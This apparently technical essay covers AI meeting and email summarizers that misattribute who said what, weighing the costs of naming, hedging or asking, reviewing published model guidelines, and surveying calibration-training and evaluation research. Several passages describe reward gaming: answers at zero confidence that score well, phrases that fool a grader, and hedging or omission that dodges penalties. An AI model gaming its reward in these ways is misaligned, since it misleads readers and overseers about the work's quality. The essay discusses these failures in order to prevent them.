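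Asking is worthwhile when the interruption causes less loss than the answer prevents. Without a question, the best form for the promise carries a loss of 2.0. Asking Ben would add a loss of 0.5 for the interruption, so it would reduce the total by 1.5 if he answers correctly. A question about the passing remark could reduce the loss by at most 0.86. Sending either question to all four participants would quadruple the loss from interruption.

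OpenAI (2025) described a similar trade-off in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, and look for the answer in the context or in trusted sources before it asks. For example, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different one, since a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. If the user shows it a blurry pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name of the medication, because a wrong guess could hurt someone.

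Leaving out a statement loses whatever it was worth to the reader. If the passing remark was worth only 0.5, omitting it loses less than naming Ana. Omitting the promise could mean that nobody follows up on the review, and that loss would probably be far greater than 2.0. The summary can also keep a statement and drop only the speaker if readers don't need to know who said it.

### Quotations and accusations

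A wrong name does more harm with a direct quotation than with a paraphrase, because people repeat quotations and tend to assume somebody checked them. Being vague about the speaker also matters less with a quotation, because the real speaker may recognize the words. If the wording is doubtful too, the summarizer should paraphrase.

An accusation can harm both the person it is about and the person who supposedly made it. Suppose someone at the meeting says that Chen told the customer the review was already finished. The software again gives probabilities of 0.57 for Ana and 0.90 for the two engineers, but the penalty for a wrong attribution is now 30, because it could start a quarrel between two people who have to work together. Naming Ana has an expected penalty of 0.43 × 30 = 12.9.

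"One of the engineers" has a lower expected loss under the basic rule, but that rule leaves out the suspicion the phrase casts, even when true, on the engineer who said nothing. If that suspicion adds 4, the total is 0.10 × 30 + 1 + 4 = 8. "Someone at the meeting" can't be wrong about the speaker. If its greater vagueness adds 3 and the suspicion, now spread over more people, adds 1, the total is 4. The summarizer should therefore use the broader group.

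The same problem arises when somebody admits a mistake, and it is worse with a phrase like "one of the women" or "one of the contractors", since some readers will blame the whole group. A group can also be too small to protect anyone. If Ben were the only engineer present, "one of the engineers" would identify him to everybody who knew that.

Asking may still be the best way to settle who made an accusation, but the software should ask privately. A message to the whole team that reads "Who accused Chen?" would itself cause much of the harm. If the mail program has removed the sender lines from the forwarded email, the summarizer can write "The email contains a claim that the customer caused the outage (author unclear)." This keeps the claim and marks it as a claim without attributing it to the manager.

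### Medical and legal records

At a medical visit, a coarser attribution may be almost useless. Suppose the software gives a 0.57 chance that the patient asked to try a medication and a 0.43 chance that the doctor proposed it. "Someone in the room wanted to try the medication" is certain to be true, but a nurse can't act on it. With *V* = 8 and *W* = 10, the penalty for that wording is 8, whereas the expected penalty for naming the patient is 4.3. Under the rule, the software would therefore name the patient, with a 43% chance that the record is wrong.

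Asking the doctor is much better than either form. The doctor was there and has to read the draft anyway, so confirming one line takes a few seconds. If the doctor doesn't answer, the draft should keep the line clearly marked as unresolved so that nobody mistakes it for a treatment decision.

A wrong name in a meeting record can become more harmful long after the meeting if the record is used in a legal case. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) explains that people select what goes into ordinary minutes, while AI transcripts preserve jokes, offhand remarks and statements the speaker quickly corrected. Opposing lawyers can demand these records. The article cites the law firm Fisher Phillips, which wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers in employment cases now routinely request meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries.

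A passing remark with *W* = 2 may therefore need more caution than it seems to. A 5% chance that the summary will end up in a lawsuit, where the harm from a wrong name would be 100, adds 5 to *W*. The ratio of *V* to *W* then drops from 0.5 to about 0.14, well below the gap of 0.33, so the summary should no longer name Ana. If nobody needs the remark, leaving it out may be better still. Omitting it wouldn't hide it from a court, because the company would still have to hand over any transcript it had kept.

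"Probably Ana" protects her less in a lawsuit than in the office, because her name is still in the document and a lawyer can base a question on it. With a more general attribution, the lawyer at least has to go back to the recording to find out who spoke.

### Votes and action items

A count is often the best way to generalise who voted for what. If the software swaps Ana's "yes" and Ben's "no", "three in favor, one against" is still correct. But if it mistakes two people who both said "yes" for one person, the count will be wrong, so the software should compare the total with the number of people entitled to vote. When the rules require a record of how each person voted, somebody should confirm the names before the meeting ends.

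The owner field in a task list can't hold "one of the engineers", and if the summarizer enters the wrong name, the program may send reminders to Ana and none to Ben. The summarizer could instead leave the owner blank and give Dora a task: "Confirm whether Ana or Ben promised the security review." Dora manages the project, so the summarizer doesn't have to guess who should get that task.

### How often to mark

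There are two reasonable views about how much doubt a summary should show. One is that readers soon ignore frequent marks and a summary full of them is hardly worth reading, so developers should focus on links to the recording and more accurate speaker labels. The other is that an unmarked wrong name can harm a person who may never see the summary to correct it.

There is some evidence that people tire of marks. Some participants in the transcript experiment by Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann came to ignore the underlining, and misplaced hedges in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues led people to reject correct moves. Marking uncertain speaker labels could cause the same problems, since even the least certain labels are mostly right. Neither experiment involved names in a summary, though, and readers may treat two marks differently from dozens.

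Better labels would help every reader without adding marks, but they won't remove the need for marks soon. Even if each name had only a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, about 18% of summaries with 20 attributions would contain at least one wrong name.

Links don't help people who hear about a summary secondhand. If Dora tells a director that Ana missed her deadline, the director and Ana may never see the link.

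Evidence from medicine supports the concern about unmarked names. The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed described wrong attributions, but interviews can only reveal mistakes that somebody noticed. They can't show how many wrong attributions stay in the record, or whether marks would have caught them. Marks would also add to the work of reviewing notes, which AI scribes are supposed to reduce.

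In law, there is good evidence that people worry about these records, but little evidence of how often wrong names cause harm. PYMNTS reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers from meetings, mainly because an accurate record can be used against a client. The attorney Justin Daniels told Bussewitz that he won't discuss "anything substantive" until the notetaker is off. Some lawyers evidently prefer no AI record of such sensitive conversations, and marking uncertainty about speakers more clearly wouldn't change that.

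The two views are easier to reconcile when the cost of a mark is compared with what it prevents. A mark on a name is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *W* × chance that the reader checks > cost of the mark

If the penalty for adding a mark is 0.5 and readers check half of the marked names, the left side exceeds the right when (1 − *p*) × *W* is more than 1. A promise with *W* = 10 should therefore be marked if the name is less than 90% certain, and a passing remark with *W* = 2 only if the name is less than 50% certain.

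Readers who tire of marks are less likely to check them. If the chance of checking falls to one in ten, (1 − *p*) × *W* must exceed 5. The promise is then worth marking only if the name is less than 50% certain, and the remark never is. Marking trivial remarks therefore makes the marks on promises less useful. A good summary would often mark doubtful names on commitments, decisions and accusations, and almost never elsewhere.

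### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current Model Spec, organized around five values, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

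A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should use context, such as earlier conversations, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of quietly deciding. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one with changed bank details. The model should also consider the audience, because information that suits a private answer may be out of place in an email to colleagues.

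These principles support marking a doubtful name, but the accounts by Cornelißen and Newsroom America include no rule about attribution in summaries. The closest thing is the distinction between what the user said and what the model inferred, which concerns only the user. That distinction could naturally extend to everyone in a meeting. If the model worked out the name "Ben" from Ana's question, the name would be an inference, and the reader should be able to tell that it is.

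The October 2025 version went into more detail about uncertainty. Its rule of thumb was to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more cautious when more is at stake. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking fits the cost rule but can't replace it. If the summary says "probably Ana", it has a 57% chance of being a hedged right answer and a 43% chance of being a hedged wrong one. Whether that is better than leaving the speaker out depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, and the ranking gives only their order. It also omits true but vague answers such as "one of the engineers". By default, the model was to avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", so the user or developer would have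 had to request "Ana (57% likely)".

Some of this wording may have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August revision that removed outdated guidance and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

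Anthropic trains its Claude models with a published constitution that describes the values and behavior it wants from them. The announcement of the constitution lists honesty as part of being "broadly ethical" and refers to "high standards of honesty", but it doesn't mention attribution in summaries. Anthropic mostly prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgment instead of setting a rule for each situation. It also gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and a rule about attribution would fit among them.

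Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. A developer who wants a notetaker to mark doubtful names should therefore specify when and how, then check that it does.

### A request for names only

Suppose Dora asks for a table of tasks and owners with "names only". She may want a compact table, without job titles or explanations, and not have thought about doubtful names. Or she may know that some names are uncertain and want the best guess anyway.

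The 2025 Spec treated honesty as a default that an explicit instruction could override but an implied one could not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules in the current version are also defaults that users and developers can change. A request about format doesn't clearly permit hiding doubt, so the summarizer should look for a way to show that doubt within the format.

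In an example from the 2025 Spec, a developer asks the model to translate some code into JavaScript and output only valid JavaScript. The developer doesn't specify where the code will run, and asking would break the instruction. In the recommended answer, the model assumes a common environment and states this in a code comment, so the output is still valid JavaScript. Writing "Ana or Ben" in Dora's table would likewise show the uncertainty without breaking the format, because the entry contains only names.

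If Dora explicitly asks for one best guess per task, the summarizer should write "Ana". Dora knows this is a guess, but Ana and anyone who receives the table later do not. The software can record the uncertainty in the data behind the table and offer to show it when Dora shares the list or sends the tasks to their owners.

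## Training a summarizer to signal doubt about sources

A developer can instruct a summarizer to mark doubtful names, but the usual ways of training language models push the other way.

### Why ordinary training rewards a guess

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate example summaries written by people. These writers usually know who said what, so they write "Ben will finish the security review by Friday" without a hedge. If the model's copy of the transcript has wrong or missing speaker labels, the example still names Ben with no hedge, so the model learns to name speakers this way however weak the evidence is.

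In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the grader gives one point for the right name and nothing otherwise. If there is a 57% chance that Ana is the speaker, naming her scores 0.57 points on average, while "speaker unclear" scores zero. Even a name with a 5% chance of being right would score higher on average than "speaker unclear". "Ana" and "probably Ana" also get the same score, so this scoring doesn't teach the model when to add "probably".

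In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with this kind of reward. Its accuracy on a set of difficult questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But its stated confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and its average calibration error on six other sets of questions rose from 40% to 46%.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives late October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

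High accuracy doesn't stop a model from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

Developers can change this behavior, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The company's overall ranking now gives developers some reason to discourage guesses, because accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the weight and avoiding wrong answers counts for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

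These rates concern facts a model recalls from training. They don't show how often it guesses at a name in a transcript, where the evidence is in its input.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward in July 2025. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence from 0 to 1. The reward is:

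reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared gap, averaged over many answers, is the Brier score. The table applies this to the answer "Ana" when it has a 0.57 chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 0.57 | 0.815 | −0.325 | 0.325 |
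| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating 0.57 costs 0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57², or 0.245 on average. Stating certainty costs nothing if Ana was the speaker and 1 if she wasn't, which is 0.43 on average. For any chance *p* of being right, the average cost works out as:

average cost = (*q* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*)

The model can't change the second part once it has chosen a name. The first part disappears only when the stated confidence equals the real chance that the name is right, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly.

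The average reward is also highest for the most likely name. If the summarizer reports its confidence honestly, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². That is 0.325 for Ana and about 0.11 for Ben, who has a 0.33 chance.

Both parts of the reward matter, because a model rewarded only for calibration could write "Zoe promised the review" with a confidence of 0 when nobody called Zoe was there. It would get a perfect score, since the gap between confidence and outcome would be zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods based on calibration alone allow this, especially with larger models. Under RLCR, the answer "Zoe" gets a reward of 0, less than "Ana" with an honest confidence.

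The choice of penalty matters for the same reason. Another common penalty, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, also rewards honesty but has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared gap, an honest "Ana" would score about −0.11 on average, while "Zoe" with a confidence of 0 would still score 0, so the model would score higher by giving an answer to which it assigned no chance of being right.

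### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the necessary paragraphs, a third had one, and a third had neither. The table gives the accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and on six other tests, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense:

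| Version of the model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| The same, with a second model rating its answers | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and removed most of the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still large, at 21%. The model could also give high confidence to contradictory answers. For example, it might attribute a statement to Ana with 70% confidence in one run and to Ben with 60% confidence in another.

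Although the model was well calibrated, its confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well, either. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the separate rating model, the figure was 66%.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of doubts did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 3% to 9%, but its responses were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 37% to 34%. Similarly, merely telling a summarizer to think about who might have been speaking may do little to improve its calibration.

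On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 26% to 10% with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers also showed the model 500 examples of doubts written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before the reinforcement learning. This improved calibration further but reduced accuracy on unrelated tests from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

Each of these tests involved one answer and one confidence level. A summary may contain twenty attributions, and it has to express any doubt about them in readable sentences.

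### Training on hedged sentences

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (September 2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to hedge in ordinary language. To measure how much confidence a sentence expresses, they first had four leading models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. Five people then rated each of 10,000 resulting sentences for confidence from 0 to 100.

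Many raters misunderstood the task or disagreed. The researchers discarded ratings far from the typical range, and only 1,622 sentences still had at least three ratings. They note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

They then trained a small model to convert a sentence to a number. On the sentences with reliable ratings, its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task. The small model also runs locally at almost no cost, so it could score the millions of sentences that a model writes during training.

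To teach hedging, the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer each of the 200 questions ten times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning. They matched this to one of the five levels and trained the model on sentences written at that level, 8,000 examples in all. The table shows the ECE on two sets of factual questions, leaving out those that the model declined to answer:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | NQ-Open |
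|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 77.8% | 44.0% |
| Told to hedge when unsure | 71.5% | 40.7% |
| Trained on hedged sentences | 75.5% | 28.4% |

Training helped a lot on NQ-Open but very little on SimpleQA, even though the training questions came from SimpleQA. Telling the model to hedge worked better on SimpleQA. Instructions aren't reliable either, since they reduced the error from 54% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4 but hardly changed it for GPT-5.

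This method would need a different way to estimate doubt about attributions. Comparing repeated answers can't reveal a wrong speaker label, so the training examples would teach the model to be sure of the wrong name. The model should instead hedge according to how often similar attributions turn out to be right.

### Rewriting the text afterwards

A developer may be unable to retrain the summarizer, for example if another company runs it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, presented a method in May 2026 that leaves the original model alone and edits what it writes:

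1. The software estimates the confidence in an answer. It can use the wording, the probabilities of the words, or the agreement among 20 answers to the same question.
2. It corrects the estimate with a formula fitted to answers that people or software have already checked. If answers with an estimate of 0.90 are right only 57% of the time, the formula moves 0.90 towards 0.57.
3. It looks up the five phrases that express the corrected confidence most closely. The list records both the average confidence that readers perceive in a phrase and how much they vary.
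4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those phrases.

The researchers tested this on five open models and three sets of questions, using 30% of each set to fit the formula. Agreement among the 20 answers was the best source of confidence. With it, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45–59%. When the formula was fitted on a different set of questions, the reduction was still 30–62%. Without the list of phrases, the rewriting model's wording followed the intended confidence less closely.

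The researchers used three small language models in place of the readers, so the results depend on how well those models judge hedges. But they also compared the models' judgments with the human ratings from Tao and colleagues.

For a notetaker, the first step could take its estimate from the diarization software. The rewriting step is risky because the method measures confidence in an answer as a whole, so a hedge on the date could score as well as one on Ana's name. The software should give the editor a fixed pattern, such as "Someone, probably Ana, promised…", and check that the rest of the sentence is unchanged. The method also can't supply doubt that is missing from the original estimate. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the result depends on that estimate.

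### Scoring what a reader would believe

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training a model on its readers' forecasts. They call a model's text calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if a doctor relies on notes that give a diagnosis a 60% chance, that diagnosis should be right about 60% of the time.

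The researchers started with questions that had known answers and turned each into a request for a paragraph on the subject. The training had two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs for each request, and another model combined them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the combined paragraph would give the first with high confidence and mention the second as unlikely. Llama 2 then learned to imitate these combined paragraphs.

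In the second stage, a simulated reader used the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. The logarithm doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers here, because they would leave the reader unable to find the correct one.

The trained model was much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, none of which were part of the training.

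This approach suits attribution because it can score any wording. RLCR needs one answer and one number, but a reader can form a view about who spoke from "probably Ana", "Ana or Ben", "one of the engineers" or a missing name.

### A proposed recipe for attribution

None of these experiments trained a summarizer to mark doubtful names. The following recipe is a proposal that combines their methods:

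1. Collect meetings whose speakers are known, for example because everyone wore a headset, and email threads with intact sender lines. List the commitments, decisions and other important statements in each, with their true sources.
2. Corrupt the labels at known rates. Swap two speakers on some lines, merge two people under one label, move the boundary between two turns, or remove the sender lines from a forwarded email. Leave many inputs untouched.
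3. Add confidence tags to some of the inputs, such as the "low", "med" and "high" used in SEAL. The tags should be as imperfect as real ones, with some wrong labels tagged "high" and many correct ones tagged "low".
4. Have the model summarize each input in the normal way.
5. Use a separate model to find each attribution in the summary and convert it to a probability for every participant.
6. Compare those probabilities with the truth, and use the result as a reward alongside the usual scores for content and readability.

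For the comparison, the software can take the gap between the probability given to each person and the correct value (1 for the real speaker, 0 for everyone else), square the gaps, add them up and halve the total. With two possible speakers, this equals the penalty in RLCR.

Suppose the real chances for the security review are 0.60 for Ana, 0.35 for Ben and 0.05 for Chen. The table shows the average penalty for four wordings, with invented but plausible readings of each:

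| Wording | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dora | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| "Someone at the meeting" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| "One of the engineers" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| "Probably Ana, possibly Ben" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.260 |

Naming Ana without a hedge scores worst here, and the most informative honest wording scores best. If the probability that Ana said it were 0.98 and the probability that Ben did were 0.02, naming Ana without a hedge would have a penalty of 0.02 and would beat all the other wordings.

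People need to check the fifth step. If the separate model misreads certain phrases, the summarizer can learn to use them because they score well, even if they mislead Dora. The separate model should also record what each hedge applies to, so that doubt about Friday doesn't count as doubt about Ana.

### Signs of corruption in the input

The model can learn which names to doubt only if something in the input distinguishes wrong labels from right ones. Suppose a developer swaps Ana's and Ben's labels on a random 20% of lines, adds no tags, and uses lines so neutral that either engineer could have said them. The corrupted lines then look exactly like the clean ones, so the model can do no better than treat every name as 80% certain, for an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It would be perfectly calibrated, but Dora would see the same hedge on every name.

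Now suppose a quarter of the lines are tagged "low". Half of the labels on those lines are wrong, compared with a tenth of the labels on the other lines, so the overall error rate is still 20%. The model can assign a confidence of 0.5 to the tagged lines and 0.9 to the rest. Its average penalty falls to 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13, and Dora can see which names to check.

Tags are only one possible sign that it is unclear who said what. Ana may appear to answer her own question, Dora may say "Thanks, Ben" straight after a line labelled Ana, or an email may change from "we" to "your company" mid-paragraph. Damani and colleagues' training questions also had a visible sign, because the model could detect that necessary paragraphs were missing.

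A summarizer can learn when to doubt an attribution only if its input contains signs that the attribution may be wrong. A grader who knows the truth can easily overlook this requirement. If the developer penalizes the model for errors that nothing in the input could reveal, the model can improve only by becoming less certain about everything. The same signs must also be present when the product is in use. A summarizer trained on transcripts with confidence tags will learn little of use if the company's transcription service doesn't return those tags.

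### Hedging everything

Even when there are signs of which names are doubtful, the model may learn to hedge on every name. In the example with tags, telling the lines apart reduced the penalty only from 0.16 to 0.13, so the incentive to do so is weak. Including many clean inputs strengthens it, because the model is then penalized repeatedly for hedging on names that are certain.

Another remedy is to add a small penalty for each mark of doubt. For a choice between two people, a plain name adds (1 − *p*)² more to the average penalty than an honest confidence of *p* does, so marking lowers the total only when that amount is greater than the penalty for the mark. A penalty of 0.01 would lead the model to mark names it is less than 90% sure of, and a penalty of 0.25 would lower that threshold to 50%. These are the thresholds worked out earlier for a promise and a passing remark, so the developer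 could use the smaller penalty for commitments and the larger one for small talk.

Damani and colleagues tested the squared penalty on question answering, and the confidence their model reported varied from question to question. None of the training studies described here included a penalty for marking doubt.

### Avoiding names and hard statements

The model can also avoid penalties by leaving out information. It might drop the name ("The security review will be ready by Friday"), refer to "someone", or omit the promise. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model that declines to answer can withhold valuable information. A summary that omits a promise can do the same.

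A developer can prevent this by deciding what to ask before the model writes. The questions, such as "Who promised the security review?", come from the list in the first step of the recipe. If the summary omits the promise, the reader can only guess among the four participants, and the penalty is 0.375. That is higher than the penalty for "probably Ana, possibly Ben" but slightly lower than the penalty for "Ana" alone. A separate penalty for missing content would remove any remaining advantage of leaving the promise out, since Dora also loses the date.

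Band and colleagues tried the main part of this remedy on paragraphs about factual subjects. They took their questions from an existing collection, so the model couldn't avoid a hard question by changing the subject. RLCR gives a point for a right answer for a similar purpose, and accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that it worked. None of these studies tested whether a meeting summary still included the hardest statements.

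### Learning the artificial noise

Random swaps of speaker labels are easy to produce but don't resemble the mistakes of diarization software, which happen mostly with short replies, overlapping speech and similar voices. The software can also give two people the same label, which can affect every line they say, while a random swap affects only one line. A model trained on random swaps might learn to detect a single out-of-place sentence but miss two speakers who share a label for an hour.

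If most out-of-character lines in the training data are corrupted, the model will also learn to mark all such lines as uncertain. When Chen from sales really does offer to help with the security review, the summary will then name the speaker as "possibly Chen", even if his voice was clear.

The best remedy is to train on real diarization errors. The developer can play the recordings through a laptop microphone in a noisy room, run several diarization systems on them, and keep the resulting errors and confidence scores. The training data should also include surprising statements with correct labels. The developer can leave one diarization system out of the training and check whether the summarizer detects that system's errors.

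There is only indirect evidence that training on artificial problems carries over to real ones. Training on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed improved calibration on tests with nothing removed. In the *HEAR Who Said What* experiments, training on clips with swapped voices helped a model match voices to sentences, but the test clips had swapped voices too. Comparing artificial with real labelling errors would be fairly easy, because the speakers in collections such as the AMI meetings are already known.

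### Losing calibration on new kinds of input

A summarizer trained on business meetings in English may be badly calibrated on a medical visit, a phone call in Spanish or an email thread. RLCR's error rose from 3% on familiar questions to 21% on unfamiliar ones, and the examples DeepSeek-R1 wrote reduced accuracy outside mathematics. Training on more kinds of input should help, but it can't cover every microphone and email program.

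The rate of corruption can cause the same problem. If 20% of the labels are wrong in training but only 5% are wrong in the product, the summarizer will hedge too often. The model needs many corrupted lines to learn from, so correcting its confidence after training may be easier than matching the product's error rate.

The formula in the second step of Yeh and colleagues' method can do this. The developer would ask people to check a few hundred attributions from the new kind of meeting, spread over as many meetings as possible, and would then fit the formula to the results. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it doesn't need much data. It can lower all the confidences or spread them out, but it can't change their order, so it won't help if the summarizer gives low confidence to the wrong names.

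Yeh and colleagues tried this for factual questions and found that even a formula from another subject helped. But a formula fitted to multiple-choice exam questions would be a poor substitute for checked attributions. The developer should also repeat the check whenever the transcription service changes its diarization model, since a "low" tag may mean something different in the new version.

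## Testing whether the signals match the errors

A developer who has trained a summarizer to mark doubtful names still has to check whether the names it marks are the ones it got wrong. The usual scores for summaries don't help much, because many of them hardly change when a summary credits people with each other's words.

### Good scores from bad transcripts

Cornell and colleagues tested how much poor transcripts degrade summaries. They used office meetings of about six minutes and 1,600 words each from the CHiME challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash summarized every competing system's transcripts in about 200 words, with instructions to keep the speaker labels and make clear who said what. The best system had an error rate of about 11% and the worst about 70%, measured by tcpWER, which counts words under the wrong speaker as errors.

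The researchers also damaged the correct transcripts in three ways:

| Damage | tcpWER |
|---|---|
| Half of the words deleted at random | 50% |
| A random speaker label on each utterance | 114% |
| Both | 101% |

The researchers generated eight summaries from each transcript to reduce the effect of chance, then scored them with three kinds of measure. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. UniEval uses a language model trained to rate texts. G-Eval uses a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-4o, to rate qualities such as relevance and consistency with the true transcript.

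The scores varied little. Summaries based on a system that got about half of the words and speakers right scored roughly as well as those based on a system that got about 80% right. G-Eval followed the transcript errors most closely, with a correlation of about −0.5, where −1 would mean scores fell exactly in step with rising errors. The correlation was about −0.3 for ROUGE and −0.15 for UniEval.

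One explanation is that summarizers recover from errors. People repeat themselves in meetings, and a language model can often infer a missing word from the words around it. The other is that the scores don't reflect the errors that remain. Cornell and colleagues consider both explanations, and each is probably true of different errors. When they discuss the damaged transcripts, they mention a clear drop in scores only for the two with deleted words. But when speaker labels are random, a summarizer has almost no evidence of whether speaker 1 or speaker 3 made a promise. The summaries of those transcripts must have contained many wrong attributions, unless they mostly avoided saying who said what.

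Some avoidance is plausible. In an example from *SAUCE* (2026), transcription and translation errors made a summary's overview of a Spanish phone call more generic but still accurate, though they distorted some of the details. In early trials by Cornell and colleagues, summaries written without an instruction to name speakers were so generic that no score tracked the transcript errors. Such a summary may get a good rating without telling Dora whom to ask about the security review.

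Studies that identified the errors directly give more reason to distrust the scores. For *What's under the hood*, annotators marked wrong references in 35 meeting summaries by an older model. These errors had almost no correlation with one version of ROUGE (−0.07) or with BERTScore (0.09). According to the paper, a measure of text predictability even favored summaries with wrong references, as long as they read fluently.

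Ratings by newer language models can also understate a change in attribution accuracy. Porada and colleagues gave a notetaker voice samples, emails and slides as well as the meeting's audio. The share of action items assigned to the right person rose from 48.5% to 69.0%, but the average faithfulness rating rose only from 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5.

### Scoring each speaker separately

Cunningham and colleagues developed a score that depends on who said what, and used it to study summaries of debates in the European Parliament. Their toy debate about doughnuts shows why they needed it. The last column gives their own score:

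| Summary | BERTScore | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore for each speaker, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, penalizes the fair paraphrase even more heavily than BERTScore does.

The new score works in three steps:

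1. A language model reads only the finished summary and extracts everything it attributes to one speaker: the issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
2. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with what that person actually said.
3. The software repeats this for every speaker and averages the results.

If the summary gives John's opinion to Paul, the reconstruction of Paul's speech will contain John's opinion and match Paul's real speech poorly.

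The method depends on its first step, extraction, so the researchers checked that step in two ways. Three expert annotators examined the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The researchers also repeated the extraction with four different models for 147 speeches, and the scores from every pair of models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

The 96% applies to the extraction, though, not to the comparison that follows. BERTScore still measures similarity of meaning, and two politicians who disagree about the same budget use similar words. In the toy debate, the paraphrase's new score is only 0.06 higher than the swap's.

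### Speaking order, language and party

The main study covered 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. The researchers chose this period because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its debates. Five models wrote the summaries: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model summarized every debate in four ways, using both the original languages and the official English translation for each, producing 2,000 summaries.

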